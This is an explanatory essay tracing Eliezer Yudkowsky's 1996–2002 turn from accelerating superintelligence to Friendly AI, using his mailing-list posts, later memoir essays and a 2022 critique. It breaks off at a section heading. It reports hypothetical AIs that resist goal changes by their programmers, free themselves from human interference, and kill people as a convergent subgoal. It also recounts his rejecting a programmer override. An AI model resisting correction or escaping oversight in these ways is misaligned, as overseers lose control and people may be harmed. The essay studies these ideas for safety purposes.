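# Eliezer Yudkowsky's turn from accelerating the Singularity to Friendly AI, 2000–2002

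## Why did Yudkowsky first want superintelligence as fast as possible?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He is best known for warning that an AI far more intelligent than humans could kill everyone. But in the late 1990s he argued that people should build superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level, as quickly as they could, and that it would discover the right morality unaided. Between 2000 and 2002 he changed his mind and decided that an AI's builders have to design its goodwill. Friendly AI, his name for such a machine and for the study of how to make one, became the institute's work.

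Much of the early argument survives in the archive of the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. Yudkowsky was 17 when he promoted his first essays there in 1996. In 1999 he started his own list for "Singularitarians", people who work to bring about the Singularity. In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he named the Extropians list as the new list's parent.

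Yudkowsky got the idea of the Singularity from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, a change he compared to the rise of human life on Earth. Yudkowsky came across the idea in a foreword by Vinge, which describes a point where extrapolation fails and the world passes beyond human understanding. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

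His preferred route was a seed AI, a program that starts less intelligent than a human and improves its own design. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) described the process with three quantities: the computing power the program can use, the efficiency of its code, and its intelligence. A more intelligent program writes more efficient code, more efficient code gets more intelligence out of the same hardware, and the cycle repeats. If each round gains at least as much as the one before, the program surpasses human ability and keeps improving, but if the gains shrink, it stalls. The philosopher Max More had suggested that AIs might not go straight from the human level to far above it. Yudkowsky granted that More could be right, but thought such a pause could last ten years at most.

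### The argument from an unknown meaning

In November 1996 Yudkowsky announced a web page about the Singularity and an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible" (*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity*, 1996). The following month another subscriber accused him of something like worship, and he explained himself.

In *Re: Singularity-worship* (December 1996), Yudkowsky's interim goal was to create a mind that could work out the Meaning of Life, since he could not. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that would justify itself, much as a First Cause would need no earlier cause, and he expected it to hold for every observer. Everyday goals lack this kind of justification. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch, but the chain ends there because the itch is unpleasant only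 as a result of evolution. He thought superintelligences, which he called "Powers" after a term in Vinge's fiction, would question their own goals too and arrive at the same Meaning of Life. He therefore concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off."

He later laid out the reasoning more fully, as the view of a younger self he called "Eliezer1997", in Yudkowsky's *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), one of the essays in the series *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. It runs like this:

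1. Either life has some meaning, or every outcome has a value of zero.
2. If every outcome has a value of zero, no choice loses anything. That case drops out of the calculation, and people can act as if life has meaning.
3. If life has meaning, humans have failed to find it in some 2,500 years of philosophy, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
4. A superintelligence could find the answer and, having found it, would act on it.
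5. So people should build one.

A small table shows the cancellation. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and suppose that if it does, building a superintelligence is worth 80 and refraining is worth 20. Both values are invented.

| | Life has no meaning (probability 1 − *p*) | Life has meaning (probability *p*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a superintelligence | 0 | 80 | 80*p* |
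| Do not build one | 0 | 20 | 20*p* |

The comparison is 72 against 18 at *p* = 0.9, and 0.8 against 0.2 at *p* = 0.01. The figure for building is four times the other for any *p* above zero, so even a person who is almost sure that nothing matters still has a reason to build.

Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 version without rereading his old pages, which he said would be too painful, but those pages do contain this step. *Singularity Analysis* gives a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless and sets that case aside because it cancels out. In *Re: FAQ Additions*, Yudkowsky (February 1999) even wrote the step as a procedure for a machine with no goals. The machine splits the world into two branches, one where some goal has a non-zero value and one where none does. All choices are equal in the second branch, so the machine acts as if it were in the first. It has then acquired a goal from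 logic alone, though it does not yet know the goal's content. He called this a formal result.

The 2008 essay names two faults in the reasoning. One is that Yudkowsky had pictured utility as a substance that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless world would contain none. The argument works just as well with 100 in both cells of the "no meaning" column, because each row gains the same amount and the gap between them is still 60*p*. Utilities record preferences between outcomes. Like the Celsius scale, they have no natural zero, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change any decision.

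Even with that correction, a case in which all options are equally good still cancels out, because it cannot help anyone choose between them. The problem was that, by his own account, once he had set the meaningless case aside, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" rigorously.

The other fault is more serious. He had thought of "should" as an essence of compellingness that would bind any mind that worked it out, and he had assumed without noticing that this is what people mean by "right". Suppose instead that human lives matter in the ordinary way, and no chain of logic obliges an indifferent mind to care. The table omits this case. Give it a probability *q*, and say that building then scores −100, because the machine kills everyone, while not building scores 20 as before. Building now has an expected utility of 80*p* − 100*q* and refraining has 20*p* + 20*q*, so building is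 the better choice only if *p* is more than twice *q*. Even after dropping the meaningless case, someone still has to estimate both probabilities.

The same gap undermines Eliezer1997's reply to anyone who feared extermination. He would answer that either wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, or there is no right thing to do and the objection fails. Within a week of the December post, Damien Sullivan, a subscriber who signed himself Twirlip of Greymist, came close to identifying the missing possibility in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). He asked why Yudkowsky assumed that a Power would be ethical once it had found a Meaning that Yudkowsky could not describe. Sullivan also replied "I care" to Yudkowsky's statement that, if human lives have no objective meaning, then ethically speaking he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

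By September 1998 Yudkowsky was no longer sure that superintelligence would be safe for humans. In *Breaker of Dreams* he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but not that this would stop them from taking humans apart, if only for efficiency. In *Singularity Analysis* he admitted that he had not had "the faintest idea" what "ethical" meant when he made his promise. He now thought human survival depended on whether superintelligences would need the atoms, value humans, or upgrade people by force, and he saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question. His dedication did not change, and he wrote that it was fairly unaffected by the odds of these outcomes anywhere between 0% and 90%. This position was more consistent than his 1996 one, but also more alarming, because he was now willing to see humanity die in creating something greater.

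### Bostrom's objection

If a superintelligence will find the correct goals by itself, goals that its programmers impose can only get in the way. Yudkowsky made this a rule in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his 1998 design for a seed AI. His "Prime Directive of AI" forbade anyone to put arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the machine. When the writer Damien Broderick asked how a limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would find arbitrary, Yudkowsky (12 September 1998) put the rule more bluntly in *Re: AI Prime Directive*: no coercions and no lies, check the reasoning three times, make sure the AI knows it can be wrong, and otherwise let it make up its own mind. The day before, in a post on the *AI Prime Directive*, he had complained to Broderick that Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics had taught everybody to think AIs need coercions. He thought the coercions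 themselves would drive a machine insane.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, first objected to Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody knows what the objective morality is. He thought the assumption was false and the argument therefore unsound (*Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, 4 December 1998). Replying in the same thread, Yudkowsky conceded only that he could have distinguished absolute knowledge from probable knowledge. He said he had never seen a rational debate in which even one side was absolutely convinced.

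The larger disagreement came two days later. Bostrom had pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind might well recognise good and bad, but would act on that knowledge only if it gave morality enough weight. He concluded that builders should give superintelligences strong moral drives, preferably ones that place a high value on human survival. On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer."

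Some of his reasons were about engineering. The builders might get the values wrong, or two of the values might conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined that a machine made to preserve humans under a rigid definition might keep them alive and screaming for unimaginable lengths of time, forbidding them to upload their minds or even to relieve their boredom. He thought people who tried to constrain a machine this way would inevitably end up "creating our own hells", and he preferred a quick death. An error in the starting values would either cancel out as the machine improved itself or grow with each round, and nobody could say where a growing error would end. He gave coercion a 1% chance of producing a paradise where the alternative was extermination. He cut that chance by another factor of 100 because people would also be enhancing their own minds, and somebody would have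 to impose the same constraints on them.

Yudkowsky also had a moral reason. Bostrom wanted to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans whether or not kindness turned out to be moral. Yudkowsky thought this would be as wicked as torturing children to death, because it meant biasing the machine away from the truth for one's own benefit.

The fear of a badly specified value was serious, and it does not depend on objective morality. Bostrom (7 December 1998) answered that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words such as "good" and how they intended them to apply, so nobody has to write the definitions out by hand. In *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, Bostrom (8 December 1998) told another subscriber that the trick was to choose values under which superintelligences would not want to hurt anyone, rather than to restrain hostile ones, since a world without would-be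 criminals needs no police. Yudkowsky's remedy was to program the AI to seek correct answers instead of giving it values chosen in advance. This helps only if correct answers exist and motivate whoever finds them, which was the point in dispute. He partly admitted this, saying that there would be "a REAL problem" if Powers turned out not to be bound by morality, and he saw no way to find out except by trying.

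In February 1999 Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would start with respect for human rights as a default value but be free to think about ethics. If there were an objective morality, the AI would discover it and drop the default. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that outcome, but he still wanted the AI to have goals it could derive from reasons, and he worried that conflicting priorities from the imposed and derived goals might drive it mad.

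Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters* (26 February 1999), Yudkowsky compared two AIs with the same design. Bostrom's starts with an unexplained goal, to maximise joy, while Yudkowsky's derives its goals from what it knows. They make the same choices until each redesigns the part of itself that stores goals. Yudkowsky's AI can rebuild its goals because the reasons for them are spread throughout its knowledge, but Bostrom's may mistake its unexplained goal for a leftover of the old design and lose it. This is a decent argument for telling a machine why it has its goals. It gives little guidance on where the reasons should end, and in Yudkowsky's design they ended in an unknown goal, whose existence he had derived by cancelling out the possibility that there was none. He also wrote that until that week he had expected an AI to keep a goal system well into superintelligence, and that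 he had been "flat wrong".

### The race against nanotechnology

Bostrom had also said in December that sooner is not always better and that the builders should take as many precautions as they have time for. Yudkowsky did not think there was time. On 1 January 2000 he published two long documents about what to do, and his argument in both depends on there being a race.

Yudkowsky (2000) gave the moral case for speed in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that delay would condemn many people then living, possibly including his four grandparents, to die of old age. He also argued that delay would not change the choice, because sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence can at least have a conscience.

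Yudkowsky feared a war fought with nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that made nuclear war unlikely, but that nanoweapons lack these limits and a war fought with them could wipe out the species. At the current rate of progress, he expected nanotechnology around 2010 or earlier, AI around 2020, and the copying of human minds into computers around 2040. Nanotechnology would therefore come before AI, but he thought AI was comparatively easy to speed up, so he set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and preferred 2005. He rejected slowing nanotechnology instead, because he thought a ban would hand it to rogue states or terrorists and invite regulation of AI too. He wrote, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all", about the sort of Singularity people should aim for.

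Yudkowsky thought a single team could not move fast enough, so he planned to start an industry. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, as programmers had done with the Linux operating system. Its first products would be modest tools that help programmers find bugs and write code. Companies would adopt the tools to save money and would pay for improvements, and the tools would grow more capable until one could optimise itself. A final project would then run the seed AI on rented supercomputers. He guessed that $100,000 would be enough to begin, with $300,000 available to guarantee three years. If governments interfered, the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or go underground. The plan included little about supervising the last stage. Some months earlier, in *Re: Singularity?* (August 1999), he had written that he hoped it would all be over "before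 anyone has time to panic".

The argument from the race with nanotechnology does not depend on the argument from meaning, because somebody who is sure that nanotechnology will kill everyone should prefer an AI of unknown character to certain death. But it requires the forecasts to be roughly right, and Yudkowsky himself admitted that he found the descent into war hard to picture. The count of daily deaths supports haste less than it seems to. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means about 55 million deaths, or 0.9% of the six billion people then alive. Even if the Singularity would end all death at once, a year of precautions would save more lives than it lost if it raised the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. Only someone who thought precautions useless or harmful could ignore this, and the argument from meaning had given Yudkowsky grounds for thinking so.

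### The Singularity Institute

The plan also called for a nonprofit to raise money and employ programmers. Yudkowsky had been looking into this since at least September 1999, when he asked the Extropians list, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, how two older futurist organisations, the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, had found their first funders and members. He was extremely reluctant to found the nonprofit himself and advertised in the plan for someone with more charisma. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel), according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

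Within weeks he marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed, so he planned to have a private research team design it and made the open-source industry a fallback.

For its first years the institute gave its purpose on Form 990, the annual return of an American nonprofit, as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Nonprofits file that form after the year it covers, so the wording is poor evidence of what the founders intended in July 2000. In April 2001, closer to that date, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute could now take tax-deductible donations. His longer notice to the Foresight Institute, published as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, states that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity"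 by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. It also lists Friendly AI, described as "goal architectures for benevolence", among the subjects the institute was studying.

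## When and why did he decide that friendliness has to be designed?

Yudkowsky had been changing his mind for at least a year when the institute listed Friendly AI among its subjects in April 2001. His posts to the Extropians list date the change fairly well. In March 2000 he offered to give an AI some default goals, in case it found none of its own. By November he was writing a document on the problem and admitted he had once taken it too lightly.

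### Default goals

On 13 March 2000 Yudkowsky answered den Otter, a subscriber who wanted to upload his own mind into a computer before anyone handed power to a superintelligence. They were arguing about the "Sysop", Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for the physical world and stop people from harming one another. Both men thought an AI's motives were "a coinflip", meaning it might be nice or it might wipe everyone out. They agreed that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. Nobody knew whether such a mind would find its own motives or keep the ones it started with.

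This was a large retreat from 1996, when Yudkowsky had promised that the Powers would be ethical. But he had not given up on objective morality. In the same post he wrote that above some level of intelligence, higher than any living human's, a mind can see which moral decisions are objectively correct. He also proposed giving the AI "suggestions" that aimed at the happiest outcome for humanity, which it would follow if it discovered no different motives. He defended them with his old logic that if no objective morality exists, no outcome is objectively worse than any other, so a happy one for humans can't be a mistake.

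Yudkowsky did not intend the suggestions to be fixed rules. He thought a suggestion would last only if the AI would come up with it again after somebody deleted it. The AI therefore had to understand the desires behind each suggestion, which would also let it supply any he had missed. Bostrom had made a similar point to him in December 1998, that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good".

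Yudkowsky used the same test to reject a plan that might have calmed den Otter. Under the plan, the AI would pause before it was smart enough to discover an objective morality, upload humanity, give everyone a very long holiday, and only then continue. But an AI that did not yet know whether objective morality existed would want to upgrade itself a little further to find out, and Yudkowsky thought it would be right to do so.

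None of this made him want to slow down. He asked den Otter to imagine a thousand people uploading themselves and then fighting over the Solar System. If attack beats defence, as he expected, one survivor ends up owning everything, and each of the thousand, if equally matched, has one chance in a thousand of being that survivor. A treaty would guarantee each of them a thousandth of the Solar System, which is the same amount of matter on average. Nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass, so all of them should prefer the treaty, and they would need a Sysop to enforce it. People would end up building a Sysop anyway, he argued, so they should build it at maximum speed, before a nanotechnological attack or a truck killed them.

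The argument gives den Otter a reason to want a trustworthy Sysop, but not to expect that the first one built will be trustworthy, which Yudkowsky had just called a coinflip. When den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop, Yudkowsky replied that he had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it because he thought the public anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of not having one.

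### The autumn of 2000

On 14 September, seven weeks after he founded the institute, Yudkowsky told the list that at some point he needed to drop his other work and write a web page specifically about Friendly AI. He now believed that programmers could give an AI default goals in case life has no meaning, which he had not believed two years earlier.

His confidence came partly from his own history. In 1998 he had expected an AI to manage with "Interim" goals, which it would derive for itself while it looked for the meaning of life, and he would have professed no other goals himself. Since then he had split his own goals into two sets, one for a world where morality is objective and another for a world where it is subjective. He had made that change himself, so he hoped that an AI built on the same model would not revert to Interim goals alone. This is thin evidence, because it comes from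 one person, who started out with a human's attachment to human life.

He was replying to Samantha Atkins, a subscriber who feared that any intelligent system would rebel against people who stood in its way. Yudkowsky agreed that a Sysop would free itself from human interference, for instance by inventing its own nanotechnology, but he did not think it would get rid of the humans. He distinguished a supergoal, which a system wants for its own sake, from a subgoal, which it wants only as a means. If an AI's supergoal is to be friendly to humans, independence is only a subgoal that serves it, and killing humans to become independent would defeat the purpose.

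He used the same distinction less carefully in October, after giving a talk on Friendly AI at a gathering of the Foresight Institute's senior associates. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was in the audience. According to Yudkowsky, Minsky warned that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe people out to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky took this for a subgoal "stomping" on a supergoal and wrote that he had given up on Minsky unless something new came up.

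But Minsky's imaginary machine does not make that mistake, because its supergoal is to solve the problem and does not include human survival. In March, Yudkowsky had conceded that destroying humans might be valid reasoning for an AI that wanted to manufacture shoes. If he reported Minsky's remark correctly, it was a good illustration of why someone has to design the supergoal.

He was more cautious about Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI called Webmind. Goertzel expected a friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the increase would be very fast, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for a fast one. He was now recommending a precaution against a scenario that Goertzel thought unlikely, although in 1998 he had resisted when Bostrom asked for as many precautions as time allowed.

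The next day Damien Broderick said that mainstream AI researchers would probably find all this premature, as if the designers of a horse and buggy had tried to make the windshield safe at supersonic speed. Yudkowsky answered that things would look different on the day they built a self-improving horse and buggy.

Yudkowsky made his plainest admission on 6 November, in a reply to a subscriber called Spike. He wrote that he "used to be somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed objective morality by default. He had also been thinking about the subject in moral terms, but now believed he could state all of it as cause and effect.

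### The list of January 2001

In January 2001 another subscriber, Jim Fehlinger, wrote that Yudkowsky had often called humanity's ultimate fate unimportant, provided that the species lasted long enough to create a superintelligence. Dale Johnstone objected that Yudkowsky surely cared about the people now living. On 16 January Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone for putting it perfectly. He wrote that his default assumption had moved from objective morality to Friendly AI, and he listed what else had changed and what had not. Three beliefs, he claimed, had stayed the same since the day he first heard the word "Singularity":

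- One of the main moral reasons for the Singularity is to stop the deaths of 150,000 people a day.
- Humanity and the Singularity have no conflict of interest.
- If some part of being human turns out to be a bad idea, people should get rid of it.

He gave three examples of positions that had changed:

| Question | Earlier answer | Answer in January 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Can individuals opt out of the Singularity? | No | Yes |
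| Could it take additional effort to make a superintelligence friendly? | No | Yes |
| When will the Singularity happen? | 2025 | 2008 |

Oddly, he had cut the time left from 24 years to seven even though he had discovered that there might be more work to do. He did not explain the new date.

Yudkowsky's account of what had stayed the same was generous to his younger self. In September 1998 he had been willing to see the entire human race die, and Fehlinger's summary was closer to what he had written that year than Johnstone's defence was. A believer in his old theory could still deny any conflict of interest, because the theory held that whatever the Powers did would be right.

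### The explanation he gave in 2008

Yudkowsky's September 2008 essay *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how the change began. His former self, whom he calls "Eliezer2000", thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right. It followed that nobody could have a justified reason to fight over the project.

Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. According to his theory, if life is meaningless then nothing is right, including respecting these people's wishes. But their wishes would still give them a motive to oppose his project and support one that promised to spare them. That conflict would do harm even if life did have meaning, which was the case he cared about. Giving the AI a fallback morality would remove that motive.

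As an invented example, suppose a woman values her survival at 100 and her death at 0, and thinks there is a 30% chance that no objective morality exists. If none exists, an AI without a fallback gives her a 50% chance of survival, worth 50 to her, while an AI with a reliable fallback is worth 100. If an objective morality does exist, both AIs find it and behave identically, so the fallback makes no difference. Adding the fallback is therefore worth 15 points to her (30% of 50). This holds only if the fallback takes no extra time to build and does not disturb the search for objective morality. Yudkowsky recalled that he did not know at this stage whether the problem would be hard or slow to solve.

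Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would probably prefer to live. He felt that when someone helps out of altruism, the help should actually do what that person believes it does. He ruled out keeping quiet, partly because he thought people might invent a working lie detector before the Singularity.

The argument for a fallback left his moral theory intact but, in his telling, working on the fallback undermined the theory. To put a morality into a machine, he had to think in terms a programmer could use, and he could no longer leave the difficult part to a mysterious rightness that the AI would discover. He got better at thinking this way with practice. He concluded that it mattered only that he had worked out the details, not why he had started. His remark in November 2000 about restating everything as cause and effect supports this part of his account.

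### How well the memoir fits the posts

The conflict of interest was also real, though in March 2000 it was with den Otter. Yudkowsky told him that they were "fundamentally and mortally opposed" on whether it would be good for an AI to discover an objective meaning. Yudkowsky was willing to consider a pause if it relieved a few anxieties.

The part about Atkins does not fit the dates. Yudkowsky offered the default goals in March, four months before he and the Atkinses founded the institute, so Atkins cannot have been paying for it when the idea first came up. Yudkowsky may have merged the idea of a default, which he had by March, with the decision to work on it seriously, which he announced in September. The idea was also not entirely his own. Bostrom had proposed a default of this kind to him in February 1999, although Yudkowsky writes in the memoir that he had "just now thought of the whole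 issue".

Yudkowsky warned his readers about this sort of error in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, which he published two days later. He wrote that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he remembered the important events but was not sure of their order, "let alone what year". The essay is mostly about a later realisation, which one commenter thought had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said.

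He was in some respects too hard on himself when he later wrote that in 2001 he was shifting his beliefs only gradually and never said outright, "I was wrong before." By then he had already told Spike that he used to be cavalier, and told the whole list that he had reversed his answer on whether friendliness might take extra effort. He had not yet admitted that his plan of the 1990s would have killed everyone, a conclusion he reached later. In his essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he described Friendly AI as a contingency plan that let him give up his old theory by degrees. That fits the posts of March and September 2000, but by January 2001 he was calling Friendly AI his default assumption, so he had moved further than he later remembered.

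In the same essay, Yudkowsky gave his 2001 self some credit for abandoning the plan to develop AI as open-source software. He probably didn't abandon it for safety reasons, although publishing the code would have let anyone run the AI. When he marked much of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete, he gave only an engineering reason, that a seed AI might need fewer resources. He also kept the old strategy as a fallback, which he is unlikely to have done if he had dropped it as dangerous, and his note saying so was still there when he edited the page on 25 April 2001.

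### A dispute about his judgement

Yudkowsky later became one of the most influential people warning about AI, and some readers have looked back at these years to decide how far to trust him. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field. He listed examples, which he himself called cherry-picked. The two clearest are from this period: Yudkowsky's belief that nanotechnology would soon threaten humanity with extinction, and his expectation that AI would arrive very early. *The Plan to Singularity* and the January 2001 list, with their dates of 2010 and 2008, support Garfinkel on both.

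One reply in the long discussion under Garfinkel's essay was that holding such early writing against anyone is unfair, like digging up a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation and spend years working on the threat. His argument is stronger, because Yudkowsky was asking other people for money and planning their work around his forecasts.

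Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned his pre-2002 views dozens of times. Garfinkel had acknowledged this in the essay, but could not find anywhere that Yudkowsky explained what he had learned from the failed forecasts in particular. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* and *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky analyses his mistakes about morality and minds at length, but not the dates he predicted. Someone found a passage where he discusses his early views on nanotechnology and AI timelines, but called it a somewhat obscure reference.

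A third defender argued that the young Yudkowsky was right that widespread nanotechnology would be extremely dangerous but obviously wrong about when it would arrive, and that this error is some evidence that he generally expects technologies too early. The same could be said of his date for the Singularity.

The most substantial disagreement was over what a track record is for. One critic of the essay argued that people who break new ground make big claims and get some of them wrong, so a mixed record is "the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records never made a big claim. The critic also thought that deferring to someone is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less useful for settling on exact probabilities. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker is not necessarily a good source of probabilities, and that it matters a great deal whether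 the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

Garfinkel later conceded that he had not supported his main claim well enough. He had mentioned Yudkowsky's long experience and role in developing the early arguments, but had done little to weigh these against Yudkowsky's failures, and he had picked the examples that came to mind first. He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. That bias is hard to dispute for the dates of 2000 and 2001, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt the idea that friendliness might need extra work, which Yudkowsky put in the same short list as the year 2008.

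## What did "Creating Friendly AI" and the institute's guidelines propose?

In September 2000 Yudkowsky planned a small paper on Friendly AI to accompany *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a seed AI. He released a draft for comment on 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), and by then it was more than twice as long as the rest of the design. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), appeared on KurzweilAI.net on 3 May. The institute published the full text as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) on 15 June. Ben Goertzel, whom Yudkowsky had hoped to win over the previous autumn, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

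Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition covers any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, including AIs far beyond the human level, so he ruled out methods that work only while the AI is stupid or misinformed.

The definition does not specify what counts as a benefit. Yudkowsky's working answer was "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI avoids causing pain, death or alteration that people do not want, tries to prevent these where it sees them, and tries to fulfil people's requests. He suspected that individual choice might be all that ultimately matters, so that death would be wrong only for someone who does not want to die. But he wrote little about these questions. He thought programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes, so the harder task was to build an AI that would want to find and correct them.

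Yudkowsky wanted to be cautious in the way an engineer is. To be cautious, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue would assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing it would assume ten times the expected traffic. He therefore wanted to plan for an AI that goes from its first self-improvements to superintelligence in weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology, and whose makers get no second chance. He also thought this was the most likely outcome.

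### Revenge and selfishness

Much of the first half of *Creating Friendly AI* is about motives that people wrongly expect in machines. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A human would clench their fists before thinking, because evolution built the reflex. A young AI without that reflex would notice that something hit its nose, and might decide to stand somewhere else. If it knew a little more about people, it might politely ask the attacker to stop wanting to hit it. It would think of hitting back only if it worked out that the attacker meant to hurt it, that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, and that retaliating was worth the effort. Even then, retaliation would be a subgoal, and the AI would drop it as soon as it stopped serving the supergoal.

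People often told Yudkowsky that an AI would turn a useful habit like retaliation into an instinct to save time. He replied that the instinct might be 0.01% faster, or perhaps 1%, but would sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so went against its own goals. An AI that judges the change by its present goals therefore has no reason to make it.

He gave a similar account of selfishness. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so human goals revolve around an "I". An AI's goals would do so only if somebody added that feature. He called this perhaps the most fundamental difference between a Friendly AI and an evolved human.

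This is a good answer to films about resentful robots, but an AI can be dangerous without resentment. Yudkowsky knew this and described "convergent subgoals", such as getting more computing power, which are useful for many different supergoals. An AI that can do even slightly better with more computing power has a reason to turn all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computers. He thought such a subgoal could not override a supergoal of Friendliness, because it has no value apart from the supergoal it serves. The safety of the design therefore depends on getting the supergoal right.

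### A single source of value

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the AI's only top-level supergoal. Everything else is desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts it will lead to Friendliness. In one of his examples, the future is worth 23.75 if the AI does A and 8.94 if it does not, so doing A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A is worth 83% of that, or 12.29. If the AI learns that the event does not lead to A, the event loses this value at once.

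Even self-improvement gets its value this way, because a more capable Friendly AI can do more good. Yudkowsky warned programmers against making self-improvement a separate supergoal just to get the AI to spend more time on it.

He illustrated the danger with an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and converts the solar system into computers to get more computing power, killing everyone. A Friendly AI would want the proof only because somebody asked for it, so killing that person would defeat the purpose. It could still make this mistake if it failed to think through the consequences, and Yudkowsky suggested simple alarms, such as checking how much matter an action affects. But if the programmers make the proof itself the supergoal, the AI has no reason to stop. He blamed this version on the programmers' "sheer gibbering stupidity".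 Minsky's imaginary machine had the same fault. Yudkowsky had dismissed that example in the autumn of 2000, but he now treated a badly chosen supergoal as a separate kind of failure.

A young AI will not understand why many of its subgoals matter, so the programmers have to tell it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat what they type as evidence. In his example, the AI starts by assigning a 10% probability to the idea that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to say so nine times in ten if the idea is true, and once in 10,000 if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmers would say so in 9,000 where the idea is true and in nine where it is false. After reading the statement, the AI therefore raises the probability to 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.9%.

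Most of that jump comes from the AI's confidence that its programmers rarely say such a thing when it is false. The programmers therefore have to be honest, even when frightened. If one in five of their "99% certain" statements is wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%.

### Goals the AI can doubt

The next step was to treat the supergoal as uncertain too. *What is Friendly AI?* shows why with the example of an AI in a car factory whose supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI judges the new goal by its current one. It predicts that accepting the new goal would lead it to paint fewer cars green, so it resists the change.

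Yudkowsky's remedy was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its supergoals as its best guess about something outside itself, just as a belief about the colour of the sky is a guess about the sky. The guess can be wrong, and the programmers know something about the right answer.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI gives a probability of 0.8 to "X is Friendly". A programmer then objects to X. The AI thinks an objection has a probability of 0.1 if X is Friendly and 0.9 if it is not. Its new probability is

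(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

A second, independent objection would lower the probability to about 0.05. An AI whose goal is X by definition in effect gives X a probability of 1, and the same formula then returns 1 however many people object. This AI also expects to achieve less of X if the programmers change its goal, so it has a reason to stop them.

The result depends on the figures of 0.1 and 0.9, because an AI that thought an objection equally likely in both cases would learn nothing from it. The AI's trust in its programmers also comes partly from what they tell it about themselves, as Yudkowsky admitted under the heading "An Unfortunate Circularity". He answered that the AI can test the programmers' reliability. It can check their statements about curiosity or the sky, but checking their statements about what is good is much harder, because it has no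 separate way to measure Friendliness.

He also warned that calling a number a probability does not make it one. If the AI's goals change whenever some signal arrives, the signal itself may become the AI's real goal.

### Looking behind the programmers' words

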